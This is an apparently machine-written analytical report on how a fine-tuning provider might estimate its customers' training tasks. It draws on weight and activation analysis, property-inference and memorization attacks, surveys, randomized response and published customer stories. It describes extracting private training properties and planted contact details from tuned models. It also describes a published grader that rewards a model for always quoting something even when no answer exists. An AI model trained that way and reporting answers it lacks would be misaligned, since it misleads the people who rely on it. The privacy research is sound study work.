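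### Counting training images from the weights

The idea of recovering a dataset's size from a model's weights comes from work on image generators. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 2,000 versions of Stable Diffusion. Training on fewer images changed the weights more, probably because a model overfits a small set sooner.

To estimate the size of an unknown set, their program takes each layer of the adapter and finds the most similar layer among example adapters with known set sizes. It compares the layers' singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights acts in each of its main directions. Each match counts as a vote for that example's set size, and the program picks the size with the most votes.

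| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

In the test that produced these figures, the program picked the number of training images from a fixed list, so it could never give the right answer for a set of 25 images, because 25 wasn't on the list. The program also needs example adapters trained in a similar way. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images to the training data, accuracy in the middle range fell from 86% to 60%.

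They also trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, so the model saw each example in a small set many more times. Customers of a fine-tuning service usually set the number of epochs instead, so a larger file means a longer run, which could weaken or even reverse the pattern. Later language-model studies are mostly about topics, and a provider with the file can already get its size from token or line counts.

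### Weights are harder to read than answers

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a program to read a language model's adapters from their weights alone. It scored 61% at identifying which emotions featured in the training text, where guessing scores 50%. It did better at finding other adapters for the same task, with an average ranking score of 66 out of 100. But scores varied by task, from 25 for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K to 99 for a science exam, and the program had learned from adapters for an easier version of that exam.

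*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared weights with two other sources of evidence. Rane trained 36 adapters on 18 public datasets in five categories: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. A simple classifier then predicted each adapter's category. It was trained only on adapters for other datasets, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing the dataset itself.

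The classifier was right 42% of the time using summary statistics of the weights, 61% using the model's internal activity, and 64% using the model's answers to 200 neutral requests such as "Describe your morning routine." Guessing would be right 20% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 18 datasets. The 95% interval for answers runs from 42% to 86%, and the interval for weights includes the 20% expected from guessing.

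When it used answers, the classifier often confused code with mathematics. When it used internal activity, it confused medical text with stories but recognized five of the six non-English adapters. The weights were also sensitive to settings unrelated to the data. When Rane made five adapters with thin tables 64 wide instead of 16, the classifier labeled all of them medical.

### Traces in the activations

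A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on numbers called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base models and their tuned versions over 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the tuning. At a layer halfway through, they subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over the samples. The average contained a trace of the training topic.

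Two techniques made the trace readable. The first converts the average difference into a list of related words. The second adds a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which pushes its answers towards the training data. For a model tuned on false facts about baking, the word list included "culinary", and the second technique made the model answer a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake.

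GPT-5, an OpenAI model, received this material and could send five prompts to both the base and the tuned model. It then had to describe the purpose of the tuning. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of 33 tuned models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

A correct reading of a model can misdescribe its training file, as happened with one of the 33 models. Its file contained only sequences of numbers, which researchers had produced in a way that gave the model a preference for cats. GPT-5 concluded that the training content was about cats and pets, and it received full marks because the model had learned that preference. In a census of training files, the same answer would be wrong about both the topic and the format.

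The trace seems to come from whatever all the training examples have in common, so variety weakens it. Minder and colleagues mixed general web text into a set of 40,000 documents on one subject. Adding 4,000 general documents weakened the trace considerably, and after adding 40,000, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the topic. Using fewer training documents also weakened the trace. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace, while more realistic training for a specialist field left a partial one.

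The furniture shop's messages are all of one kind, which should make its model easier to read. But a file of 100 lines is tiny compared with 40,000 documents. A tally based on these traces would probably overcount large files on a single subject and miss many small or mixed ones.

### Sharper methods from 2026

Later methods compare the scores the two models give to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and lists, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after tuning. Tokens that recur on these lists point to the tuning topic, even if the tuned model would be unlikely to write them there. This method beat activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts general text to one part tuning data.

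This method can also separate subjects within one file. Kocher and colleagues examined a model tuned on both baking and comments in computer code. When they grouped tokens that rose together, they found one group about baking, one about code, and one of word fragments in capitals from the documents' headings.

The choice of web text affects what the method finds. In a model with 52 planted quirks, Spanish text revealed a quirk involving colour words in Spanish answers. A provider that used only English text could miss what a customer's model had learned in other languages.

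Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, have the tuned model write from an almost empty opening, such as "The" or "In". At each step, they exaggerate the effect of tuning:

adjusted score = (1 + β) × log(probability in tuned model) − β × log(probability in base model)

With β set to 1, the adjustment squares the tuned model's probability and divides the result by the base model's. Suppose "cake" has a probability of 2% in the tuned model and 0.1% in the base model, while "first" has 10% in both. The adjustment takes "cake" from a fifth as likely as "first" to four times as likely.

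A language model then summarized 50 of these texts for each tuned model. For 16 of 20 models, the summary included several exact details from the training data, such as drug names or vote counts. The method can also recover formats. For a model tuned on four public reasoning datasets at once, it identified all four and reproduced their question templates. It was less reliable at detecting whether the training answers included written-out reasoning.

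### Estimating shares within a file

When a file mixes several categories of content, a provider also wants to know the share of each. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They then sampled thousands of texts from each model and had another model count how many involved a female patient.

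The average error was below 6 percentage points in every test of models trained on whole conversations. It reached 47 points in the worst case when models were trained only to produce the doctor's answers, because the patient's gender appears mostly in the patient's message. Training on example answers usually trains a model only to produce the answers, so the furniture shop's model might reveal how often the shop uses the label "damage", but very little about the furniture.

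Diagnoses appear in both halves of a conversation, so they were easier to estimate. With a Llama 3 model trained only on answers, the estimates for mental and digestive disorders were within 2 percentage points of the true shares. But the estimate was off by nearly 8 points for childbirth, whose true share was only 10.6%.

Further training can also distort these estimates. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) moved a model's output towards a chosen share, hiding the real one, by training it with preference pairs and graded attempts. A customer who runs ordinary preference training after training on example answers might accidentally cause a smaller distortion.

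### The privacy cost

Huang and colleagues treat estimating shares as an attack in both papers. Protecting each patient's record doesn't stop a hospital's model from revealing how many patients have HIV, and a company may not want competitors to know that it serves mainly poor customers. Differentially private training gives limited protection here because it doesn't hide overall patterns. A provider wants to learn those same patterns, so a competitor with enough access to the model could also make good use of a tool that works well for the provider's census.

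Tuned models can also reproduce private text word for word. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data, repeating each between one and 50 times. They prompted the tuned models with the words that came just before each item. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, reproduced 16% of the items repeated five times, 64% of those repeated ten times and 95% of those repeated 20 times. Gemma-3-1B, another small model, reproduced almost none at ten repetitions but 62% at 50.

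Their attack requires the preceding words, whereas Brzozowski and colleagues used almost empty openings. The name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in their results. The language model that wrote the training documents had put her in 25% to 56% of the documents on each of four of the five subjects. The name of a real employee who signs half of a company's support mail could probably surface in the same way. Provider staff who read such output to work out a model's topic are reading parts of the training file.

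Differential privacy prevented the leaks that Noor and colleagues looked for. With an epsilon of 5, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. But the formal guarantee covers one training example, so it is much weaker for a phone number that appears in 50. Differential privacy also sharply reduced Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

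A different technique tests whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, fine-tune the model on part of the suspected dataset, then compare its continuations of the remaining texts before and after. The continuations tend to change more if the model had already trained on the dataset. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the test ranked a dataset used in training above an unused one about 98% of the time. It also distinguished books in GPT-3.5's training data from other books. The test needs only the model's text, not its probabilities.

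A provider could use this test to count the customers who train on GSM8K, but at Xiong and colleagues' estimate of $156 per test, checking 400 tuned models for that one dataset would cost about $62,000. Searching the uploaded files for GSM8K's questions would cost almost nothing. The test can't reveal the contents of an unknown private file, because whoever runs it needs a copy of the suspected data. Xiong and colleagues tried it only on data used to build base models, not on customers' fine-tuning data.

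### When the file is missing

A provider that still has the training file gains little by reading the model instead. Labelling a sample of lines is easy and describes the file directly, while the model gives only indirect and often unreliable clues. Reading the model is also no more private, since it still extracts information about the customer's data and would need the same protections as a census of the files.

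Jobs that use graded attempts may be an exception, because much of what shapes those models is in the grader. The tuned model's answers could therefore reveal a task that the training file barely describes. Providers already collect answers from tuned models for safety tests and could label the task at the same time.

The case for reading the tuned model is stronger when the provider doesn't have the full training file. OpenAI customers can delete a training file and keep using the tuned model. Fireworks AI lets customers send tokens in batches, so it may never have a complete file. But customers who delete a file or keep it on their own machines presumably don't want the provider to have its contents. Recovering the topic from the weights would override that choice, so the provider should ask them first.

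Reading the tuned model is most useful to a company that hosts adapters trained elsewhere, because it receives only the weights. Han and colleagues note that shared adapters often come with incomplete descriptions. An adapter can't run without its base model, so the host must know the base model and can compare the tuned model with it. The host could send each adapter a few hundred neutral requests in several languages, have a language model choose labels from a short list, and discard the answers.

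If the labels were about as accurate as Rane's, roughly a third would be wrong. The host might still learn that code adapters are common, but it couldn't reliably count a rare category. Customers' requests would probably show the task more clearly for adapters in regular use, if the contract lets software read them. If nobody has used an adapter yet, the host has only the weights and any description the customer supplied.

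## Asking customers: enterprise surveys

Customers know what they train their models on, so a provider could ask them instead of analyzing their files or models. Investors and software companies already survey businesses about AI every year. Most of their questions are about AI in general, and the figures from the few about fine-tuning vary widely with the wording.

### A survey of 100 large companies

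The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz publishes a yearly survey of executives who buy AI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the January 2026 results, from 100 chief information officers and other senior executives. Their companies each had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees. An outside vendor ran the survey and chose participants from its own database rather than at random. Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI. They also disclose that Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, whose models 78% of the surveyed companies use in production.

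The survey found that OpenAI leads in general chatbots, company knowledge management and customer support, while Anthropic leads in software development and data analysis. These results cover AI use in general, not fine-tuning specifically. The survey report has only one sentence on fine-tuning, which states that large companies have moved away from it towards writing better prompts and sending each task to a suitable model, while startups often use tuned open models. That sentence gives no percentages, and the survey didn't include startups.

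The previous edition, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), quotes a company that put its training data into a long prompt instead of fine-tuning and got almost equivalent results. Prompts are also easier to move to a new model. Companies with very specialized needs still fine-tune. For example, one streaming service tunes open models to improve video search.

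### How far off 100 answers can be

If the 100 executives were a random sample, the margin of error for any percentage would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of respondents)

The factor of 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true share in about 95% of samples. For a share of 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. For a share of 5%, it is about 4 points, so the true figure could be from 1% to 9%. A use that none of the 100 executives mention could still occur at up to 3% of companies.

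The margin of error grows when a question applies only to companies that fine-tune. If 26 of the 100 companies surveyed fine-tune, and half of those train classifiers, the margin of error on that 50% estimate is 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 385 companies that fine-tune, which means surveying nearly 1,500 companies to find them.

The formula doesn't cover errors from choosing participants non-randomly. To check for these, Wang and colleagues compared their results with data from Yipit, a research company, on about 1,000 medium and large companies. Yipit found about 85% using OpenAI and 55% using Anthropic, while the survey found 78% and 44%. The 11-point gap for Anthropic is at the edge of what chance could explain, although Yipit also counts companies that only use a vendor's applications. Nobody could run the same check on a survey of fine-tuning tasks,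 because there are no outside figures.

### One survey with four different answers

Surveys of engineers have larger samples and include direct questions about fine-tuning. In May and June 2026, the software company Notion, the investment firm Amplify Partners and the web-hosting company Vercel surveyed more than 1,000 people who build with AI. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* presents many of the results, and Yaron (2026) presented others in a conference talk, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*. About 68% of respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people.

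*The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) covers the previous year's survey, which had 500 respondents. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, published *State of Agent Engineering*. DataTalks.Club, an online community of data professionals, published *AI Engineering & LLMs*.

| Survey | Respondents | Question or description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaron, 2025 | 500 | Fine-tuning the models they use | 41% |
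| LangChain, late 2025 | 1,340 | Organization is not fine-tuning | 57%, so about 43% are |
| DataTalks.Club, 2025–2026 | Not stated | "Which AI application patterns do you use?" | 29% |
| Notion, 2026 | 1,053 | "Which techniques are you using to adapt or improve model behavior for your product?" | 26% |
| Yaron, 2026 (same survey) | 1,048 | "What models are you using?" | 17% use open models their team tuned |
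| Yaron, 2026 (same survey) | 1,048 | Whether they built or bought a fine-tuning pipeline | 52% have one or are getting one |
| Yaron, 2026 (same survey) | 1,048 | Top three considerations when choosing a model | 10% name support for fine-tuning or customization |

The last four rows come from the same survey, yet the figures range from 10% to 52%. The 52% includes teams still building a pipeline (the software that prepares data and runs training jobs) and perhaps teams that have one but no longer use it. The 17% leaves out anyone who tunes a closed model through its maker's service. It also includes teams that tune open models on their own machines, who aren't customers of any fine-tuning service.

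A change in wording might explain all of the drop in reported fine-tuning, from 41% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. In 2025, respondents who said they were fine-tuning listed reinforcement learning (the family of methods that includes training on graded attempts) among their methods. In 2026, reinforcement learning was a separate option, which 22% of respondents chose. If few people chose both options in 2026, up to 48% were doing one or the other.

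DataTalks.Club doesn't give a sample size, but its percentages for application patterns and use cases all match whole numbers of people out of 34. If 34 people answered, the margin of error on its 29% figure is about 15 percentage points.

When a survey question allows several answers, adding up the percentages can also count some respondents twice. Notion says 54% of respondents use open models, which is the 37% who use them unmodified plus the 17% who tune them. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) gives 45% for the same survey. The difference suggests about 9% do both and Notion counted them twice. A provider could make the same mistake by adding up the percentages for each task when customers can tick more than one.

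Asking what people "use" also gives a different result from asking what they have in production. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the open-model users ran them in production, compared with 63% of the closed-model users. Closed models therefore led in production, with about 45% of all these developers running them, compared with about 40% for open models. Similarly, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 47% of AI deals reach production after a company commits to exploring a product.

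Asking what share of workloads use a fine-tuned model would give yet another answer. A company that uses a tuned model in one of its 50 AI applications would say that it fine-tunes, even though only 2% of its applications use a tuned model.

None of these surveys appears to have published a breakdown of fine-tuning by task or language. The closest is the 2025 engineering survey, but its respondents' most common goal for fine-tuning was "task accuracy", which could apply to almost any task.

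### What respondents don't know

Executives can speak for large companies, but they may not know the details. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers a September survey of people at organizations with at least 100 employees, and consultants who serve them. Of those who answered, 27% weren't sure or didn't know which of their models are open-weight. Most of those running open-weight models couldn't say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. The survey had only 102 qualified respondents, so the margin of error on the 27% is at least 9 points, but this uncertainty about models is still common.

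A respondent who doesn't know which models their company runs probably can't say which team fine-tuned one on, say, German invoices. Engineers are more likely to know, at least about their own projects, but the surveys that reach them heavily overrepresent small organizations. A survey of fine-tuning customers should go to whoever prepared the training file.

### The $18 million that companies didn't spend on fine-tuning

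Survey figures can also change meaning when others repeat them. *ALTO* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about running many fine-tuning jobs efficiently, states that spending on fine-tuning grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, to an average of $18 million per organization. It cites *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024), an earlier Andreessen Horowitz article that draws on interviews with dozens of business leaders and a survey of 70 more.

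The article doesn't measure fine-tuning separately. Wang and Xu report that companies spent an average of $7 million in 2023 on API access to models, running models on their own systems, and fine-tuning combined. A summary of the findings, *5 Key Changes in Building and Buying Generative AI in 2024*, gives $18 million as the average budget for 2024. This was planned spending, since the article appeared in March of that year. Nearly all the companies planned to spend two to five times as much as in 2023.

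The fine-tuning claim is implausible. If every company in the Fortune 500 had spent $18 million on fine-tuning, the total would have been $9 billion, while Wang and Xu forecast that the whole market for model APIs and fine-tuning would reach an annual rate of at least $5 billion by the end of 2024.

Later surveys suggest that companies spent much less than $18 million even on all their language models combined. In the January 2026 edition, Wang and colleagues say average spending rose from about $4.5 million to about $7 million over two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, an article on the same survey, gives about $2.5 million for 2024 and $7 million for 2025. These figures are rough because the editions covered different groups of companies and a few heavy spenders can shift an average a lot. They also don't show how much went to fine-tuning.

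### Questions when a customer creates a job

A provider could run a better survey than any of these, because it has a complete list of its customers and can ask the person creating a job directly. The form could include three optional questions: what the model will do (from a fixed list of tasks), which languages the examples are in, and how many examples there are. The service can count the examples itself, so the third question would test how carefully customers answer. If many of them get the number badly wrong, the provider should trust their other answers less.

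The answers would also show which tasks and languages occur together. The provider wouldn't have to analyze any files, and customers would know what they had disclosed. The form could appear once for each new training file, to avoid annoying a customer who runs 90 similar jobs. The provider could then weight the answers by customer.

If the provider doesn't want to ask everyone, it should sample large and small customers separately. Suppose it has 200 large customers and 1,800 small ones. It asks all the large ones and a random 300 of the small ones, and half of each group answers:

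| | Large customers | Small customers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 1,800 |
| Answered | 100 | 150 |
| Customers each answer represents | 2 | 12 |
| Said they train on contracts | 40 | 15 |
| Estimated number who train on contracts | 80 | 180 |

Of the 250 respondents, 55 (22%) train on contracts. Weighting the responses to match the mix of customer sizes gives an estimate of 260 of the 2,000 customers (13%). The unweighted figure is too high because large customers, which train on contracts more often, are 40% of respondents but only 10% of customers.

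These weights correct for size, but not for other differences between customers who answer and those who don't. If customers who train on contracts were a third less likely to answer than others of the same size, the true share would be about 18%. The provider can look for such differences by comparing the job records of the two groups. If customers with very long examples rarely answer, for instance, it can give more weight to those who do. But it can't correct for secrecy that doesn't show up in the job records, and customers who train models for fraud will presumably lie.

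### A coin toss for sensitive subjects

Some customers won't want to tell the provider that their files cover a sensitive subject. A technique called randomized response lets them answer without revealing whether their files do.

Suppose the question is "Does your training file contain medical records?" The customer tosses a coin and keeps the result secret. If it lands heads, the customer answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was a truthful answer or the result of the second toss.

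The provider can still estimate the total, because it knows how the coins behave. On average, half of the customers answer truthfully, and another quarter say "yes" because of the second toss:

share answering yes = ½ × true share + ¼

Rearranging gives:

true share = 2 × (share answering yes − ¼)

If 300 of 1,000 customers answer "yes", the estimate is 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 10%.

A customer with medical records answers "yes" with probability ¾, and a customer without them answers "yes" with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method provides differential privacy with an epsilon of about 1.1. It also protects customers from the provider, which receives only their randomized answers.

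This protection makes the estimate much less precise. The margin of error on the 10% estimate is nearly 6 points, compared with about 2 points if 1,000 customers had answered directly and honestly. Randomized response therefore needs about nine times as many respondents for the same precision. If 400 customers answered and the true share was 3%, the margin would be almost 9 points, so the method is too imprecise to measure rare subjects at a small provider.

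The method also depends on customers following the coin toss. Some people won't falsely say "yes" to a sensitive question, even when the toss requires it. If a tenth of those who should say "yes" because of the second toss say "no" instead, the estimate in the example falls from 10% to 5%.

A customer should answer only once, or reuse the same answer for every job. If customers made new coin tosses for each of 20 jobs, a customer with medical records in every file would say "yes" about 15 times and a customer with none about five times, so the provider could easily tell them apart.

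## What published customer stories show

Fine-tuning providers publish stories about named customers, usually to promote a new feature. Each story describes the customer's problem, what the customer trained a model to do, and how much better the tuned model performed. These stories give more detail about individual projects than surveys do, but the customers in them are few and unusual.

### Fifteen stories

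OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) presents three customers: the job site Indeed, the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds eight stories about training on graded attempts, including another from Harvey. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so these 11 stories partly describe past use.

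Four more customer stories come from services that are still open. Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes DraftWise, a legal start-up. Together AI describes Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy app. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks RFT* (November 2025) covers the research tool Genspark and the web-hosting company Vercel.

A dash marks anything the provider neither states nor shows in a printed prompt or grader. Language means human language, not programming language.

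| Customer | Task | Language | Format | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Explain why a job suits someone | – | Prose | – |
| SK Telecom | Summarize customer-service conversations and recognize what customers want | Korean | Conversations | – |
| Harvey (custom model) | Legal work with case law | – | – | 10 billion tokens |
| ChipStack | Connect chip designs to testing components | – | List of names and values | Under 50 examples |
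| Runloop | Write code for the payment service Stripe | – | Plan followed by code | – |
| Milo | Turn family messages into calendar and list entries | – | Structured entries | – |
| Ambience | Assign diagnosis codes to medical visits | – | Codes | – |
| Harvey (graded attempts) | Find passages that answer a legal question | English | List of exact quotations | – |
| Accordance | Analyse tax cases | English | Worked calculations | – |
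| SafetyKit | Apply content rules | – | Labels | – |
| Thomson Reuters | Review, compare and summarize legal documents | – | Long documents, prose answers | – |
| DraftWise | Draft and review contracts | – | – | – |
| Slingshot AI | Hold therapy conversations | – | Long conversations, preference pairs | – |
| Genspark | Research questions with software tools | – | Chains of tool calls | – |
| Vercel | Correct errors in generated code | – | Code | – |

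Of the 60 cells, 27 are blank: 13 for size, 12 for language, two for format and none for task. Only SK Telecom's language is stated outright. The two English entries are inferred from a prompt and a grader that OpenAI published. Many of the blank language cells probably also mean English, because writers are less likely to mention an expected language.

The two known dataset sizes are both extreme, which may be why OpenAI published them. In its guide to graded attempts, OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. According to a Together AI article, successful fine-tuning takes tens of thousands of examples. ChipStack's figure is also ambiguous, because OpenAI reports that the company prepared fewer than 50 samples for training, then refers to "this evaluation set". ChipStack may therefore have tested its models on examples they had trained on.

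The size of Runloop's dataset appears in another source. *Training an Expert Coding Agent with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Sandler, Favero and Tejankar, 2025) describes a similar Stripe project that used just 10 prompts on the platform of Predibase, another fine-tuning company. Anyone who added up stories across providers would count Runloop twice. They might also count Contoso Wellness, a wealth adviser that Microsoft invented and describes just after DraftWise.

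### What a single story can prove

A single true customer story proves that a use exists. SK Telecom, a large company, has tuned a model on Korean customer-service conversations, so a safety team that tests only in English is missing a real use. Slingshot AI, whose service has more than 50,000 users, has uploaded therapy conversations, and a failed safeguard there could hurt someone in distress.

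Stories can also show why a customer fine-tuned, which a census of training files would miss. The job site Indeed wanted to send job seekers personal explanations of its recommendations. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 let it shorten its prompts by 80%, which made each message cheaper and faster to produce. OpenAI credits this with helping Indeed grow from less than a million messages a month to about 20 million.

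According to OpenAI, Milo, which makes a scheduling tool for parents, wrote a grader because better prompts and training on example answers had not made the tool reliable enough. The grader checked whether each calendar entry was complete, correctly categorized, a duplicate or in conflict with another entry. The average score on the hardest cases rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

ChipStack's model improved mainly by learning when to leave out optional connections. The testing components it works with can have hundreds of them, and most should stay unused. A label such as "structured output" would not describe this skill. A safety team imitating the training file would want many examples where the correct answer omits most connections.

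Harvey's story includes a prompt and a grader that reveal a possible flaw in the training. Under the prompt, the model should copy passages that help answer a legal question, or return an empty list if there are none. But when the correct list is empty, the printed grader gives any answer a zero. Those examples therefore can't teach the model to return nothing, and the rest always reward it for quoting something. Harvey may have used a corrected grader or left such examples out of its data. A team could still use this page to build a realistic test of whether training on graded attempts makes models less likely to report that they have no answer.

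Some stories also help in choosing what to count, because they show that one customer can run many jobs. Slingshot AI trains three to seven times a week, which would be 156 to 364 jobs a year if each session were a single job. The real number is probably higher, because the company trains in several stages and runs experiments in parallel. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. If that means fewer than 10,000 organizations and at least 200,000 models, the average was more than 20 models each.

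### How a project becomes a story

Four of the 15 stories are about legal work, but legal work may not make up about a quarter of all fine-tuning. A project has to pass several filters before anyone reads about it, and each filter removes different training files.

Customers who get a new feature early are more likely to appear in published stories. Microsoft published DraftWise's results from training on graded attempts while still advertising that method for o4-mini as "coming soon", and OpenAI drew its eight stories from "early users". Providers presumably give early access to customers with capable engineers and a suitable task, so the furniture shop would probably not get it.

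A project also has to succeed to become a published story. All 15 stories report an improvement, so files with too few examples or contradictory labels rarely appear, and neither do tasks that fine-tuning doesn't suit. OpenAI warns that training on graded attempts won't work if the model never gets the answer right beforehand, or if careful people often disagree about the answer. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, the software company TensorZero tested this method on data extraction, coding and customer service. It called the results "complicated", and training cost 100 to 700 times as much as training a different model on example answers. The safety team still needs to know about unsuccessful projects, because customers may deploy a disappointing model anyway.

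Next, the customer has to agree to be named. This excludes files whose existence is a secret, such as those for an unannounced product or planned layoffs, as well as anything meant for fraud. A sensitive subject doesn't always prevent publication, as Slingshot AI and Ambience show. Both sell the tuned model as part of their product, so publicity helps them. It helps most of the others for the same reason, since all but two of the 14 companies, Indeed and SK Telecom, sell AI tools. A bank that trains a model to sort its internal mail has little to gain from publicity. Published stories can also leave out names. SafetyKit's model serves "one of the largest AI chatbot companies in the world", which OpenAI doesn't identify.

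The provider then chooses the stories that make its service look good. It leaves out routine work, such as sorting messages or converting dates, and anything too similar to a story it already has. It also leaves out legal but embarrassing uses, such as writing erotic fiction.

Lawyers on both sides presumably check the text, although companies rarely describe this step. They might stop a story if the training file contains patients' records, text that belongs to someone else, or answers collected from a rival's model against the rival's terms. They could also approve the story but cut where the data came from and how much there was. That would explain some of the 13 missing dataset sizes, though a marketing writer may have left the number out because it seemed uninteresting.

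Together, these filters can reverse the real proportions. The expected number of stories is the number of projects multiplied by the share that passes each step. In this invented example, 1,000 customers train models to sort internal messages and 50 build legal products:

| | Internal message sorters | Legal products |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 50 |
| Project succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| Customer agrees to be named | 5% | 40% |
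| Provider wants the story | 2% | 25% |
| Lawyers approve | 50% | 80% |
| Expected stories | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Published stories feature eight legal products for every message sorter, even though message sorters are 20 times as common among customers. A provider could correct for this if it knew what percentage of each kind of work becomes a story, but it would need to know the customer mix to calculate those percentages. More stories wouldn't help, because they would have passed the same filters.

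A provider doesn't need an outside customer's permission to write about its own teams. AWS, for instance, reports that fine-tuning reduced dangerous medication errors at Amazon Pharmacy by 33%. But a provider has at least as much reason to exaggerate its own teams' results as a customer's.

### Too many round numbers

The figures in these stories also need careful reading. OpenAI reports a 20% increase in Harvey's score for finding quotations, but that is relative to the starting score, which rose 11 percentage points, from 0.563 to 0.677 out of 1. SafetyKit's score rose four points, from 86% to 90%, or about 5% calculated the same way. Fireworks AI gives Vercel's rate of error-free code as 94% at the top of its article and 93% further down.

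Numbers are similarly loose in a much larger commercial catalogue of published AI deployments. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026) draws on this catalogue, which held 3,980 entries on 14 September 2026. The catalogue covers business AI in general, including projects such as cloud migration, so it can't show what customers fine-tune on. But many of its entries come from the same kind of promotional writing.

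The catalogue contains 1,107 claims of a percentage improvement of 100% or less, with a median of 40%. Of these, 69.7% are multiples of five and 49.8% are multiples of ten, compared with about 20% and 10% if every last digit were equally likely. AIUseCaseHub calls the numbers "suspiciously tidy" and notes that vendors reported them and nobody audited them.

Round numbers don't prove exaggeration, because writers round figures to make them easier to read, and a test with 20 questions can only give scores in multiples of 5%. But either explanation is a reason not to treat a claimed 40% as precise. A safety team shouldn't use such claims to estimate, for example, how strongly fine-tuning changes a model.

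The catalogue's measure of whether deployments last has a similar weakness. Of 153 deployments first documented in 2023 that AIUseCaseHub could judge, 97% still have live public evidence. But a web page can easily stay online after the system it describes is shut down, since companies have little reason to delete old success stories.

### Compulsory disclosure in Europe

A legal duty to publish would remove some of these filters, because a company would have to disclose its training data even if the project was dull or embarrassing. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A company that modifies someone else's model can have the same duty, but its summary only has to cover the modification.

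The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary customers are nowhere near either version. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

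calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights roughly unchanged, so a customer would need about a third as many tokens as the original training used. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the customer would need 5 trillion. Training for three epochs on 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each uses 30 million tokens, about 1/170,000 of that amount. Even a single pass over Harvey's 10 billion tokens would use only 1/500 of it.

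The lowest fixed threshold, a third of 10²³, is easier to reach, but it still takes about 79 billion tokens with a model of 70 billion weights. A well-funded company with an enormous archive could manage that, but it would be closer to building its own model than to using a self-serve fine-tuning service. Probably none of the 14 companies in the table reached the threshold with the projects described, and almost no ordinary fine-tuning customer could.

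The summaries would also describe a model's data sources rather than the tasks it was trained to do. The Act requires a list of the main collections of data that went into the model and a general description of the other sources. A company could comply by naming a licensed legal archive without revealing whether it trained the model to summarize cases, draft contracts or find quotations.

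## What every source misses, and how far the gaps can be bounded

A provider that wants to know its customers' mix can draw on seven sources of evidence, and some of their gaps overlap.

| Source | Task | Language | Format | Size | Coverage | Privacy given | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | Weak hints | Script at most | Training method, file layout | Tokens, and examples if the service counts lines | Every job on the service | Good if staff can't open free-text fields | Customers who run many jobs count too much |
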